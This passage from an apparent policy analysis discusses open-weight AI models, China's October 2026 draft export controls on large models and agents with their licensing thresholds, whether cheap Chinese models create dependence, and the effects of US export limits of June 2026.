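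Government support is small by comparison. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open models and called for giving researchers better access to computing. The following month, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, equal to about two weeks of Reflection's rent, to fully open models for science from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo. Nvidia committed another $77 million to the project.

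The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China put "Build the American Alternative" first among their groups of recommendations. Amazon built Ergo, a large coding model, for commercial reasons, which weakens the case for subsidising another. The case for subsidising models published with their training data is stronger, because they help researchers but give a cloud company little to sell.

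### What China's draft would control

The Financial Times reported on 21 July that Chinese regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls*. They were considering limits on model weights, training data and chip designs (Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*).

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The commerce ministry invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026).

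The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited list also includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code.

Other large models would be restricted, meaning that exporting their technology requires a licence. A model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains:

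- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the second test but probably not the first. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to meet the first test, almost five times as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro used. V4-Pro is too small to meet the second test, but 荣 counts it among the top ten.

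The Biden administration's controls on model weights, now withdrawn, used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations and also exempted published weights.

How the Chinese rules would work depends on how the technology leaves the country. The table summarises the explanation that 商务部 gave journalists.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Selling foreigners access through an API or app | Not covered |
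| Using technology already public through open release or papers | Not covered |
| Publishing a restricted model's weights for the first time | Licence, issued automatically |
| Running a restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installing an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Kimi K3 and V4-Pro are exempt from the draft controls because their weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, is not exempt because it is a closed model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the draft as Beijing's latest attempt to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security.

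荣 connects the draft rules to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft fits a concern about such sales, since it is strictest on sales of unpublished technology and lenient towards open release.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the interim registration system did not stop the largest Chinese release of the autumn.

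The rules could matter more for later models. Each new model is unpublished until its release, so every large release would need a licence, and Chinese officials could end automatic approval. The ban on technology for writing malicious code might also cover a successor to GLM-5.3 with stronger hacking skills, depending on how they interpret it. Many American officials would presumably welcome a ban on exporting such a model.

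### Can cheap models create lasting dependence?

The House committees claim that China is building dependence on its models. As evidence, they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also cite new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the reports that Beijing considered limiting foreign access to its best models. VentureBeat has noted a shift back towards closed models among Chinese companies.

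However, downloaded weights keep working, and a new licence normally covers only new models, so DeepSeek can't start charging hosts for V4 Pro. Users of K3 face stricter terms, but Amazon sets a similar condition for Ergo, so such terms don't in themselves suggest a Chinese plot.

Companies depend more on future models than on the ones they already have. A firm that kept using K3.1 Pro after Moonshot stopped publishing weights would gradually fall behind its competitors, and it would have to find and fix any flaws itself. An American replacement would probably be available soon. If US open-weight models keep trailing the closed frontier by as much as Ergo does, one should match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. Moving a heavily customised system to the new model could take several more months.

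Dependence is therefore a real but fairly limited risk, though it would be greater if Amazon lost interest. Open release is a business decision in the United States too, and companies reverse such decisions. Mozilla reported in September that a major US laboratory had just returned to open weights. A buyer who wants protection against both governments should keep copies of the weights and regularly test a second model.

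### The US limits of June 2026

The June export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that about two weeks after the order, the company got permission to offer Mythos 5 to selected federal agencies and companies, but Fable 5 was still unavailable on 1 July. OpenAI also scaled back its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

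Kitson reports that the start-up Lindy had recently moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify were using Chinese models. All three wanted to cut costs, so these cases don't show that the June limits drove companies to Chinese models. DeepSeek's 75% price cut in May explains its growth that summer at least as well. The limits probably had more effect on how foreign customers judge the risk of relying on American models, by showing that Washington could interrupt access overnight.
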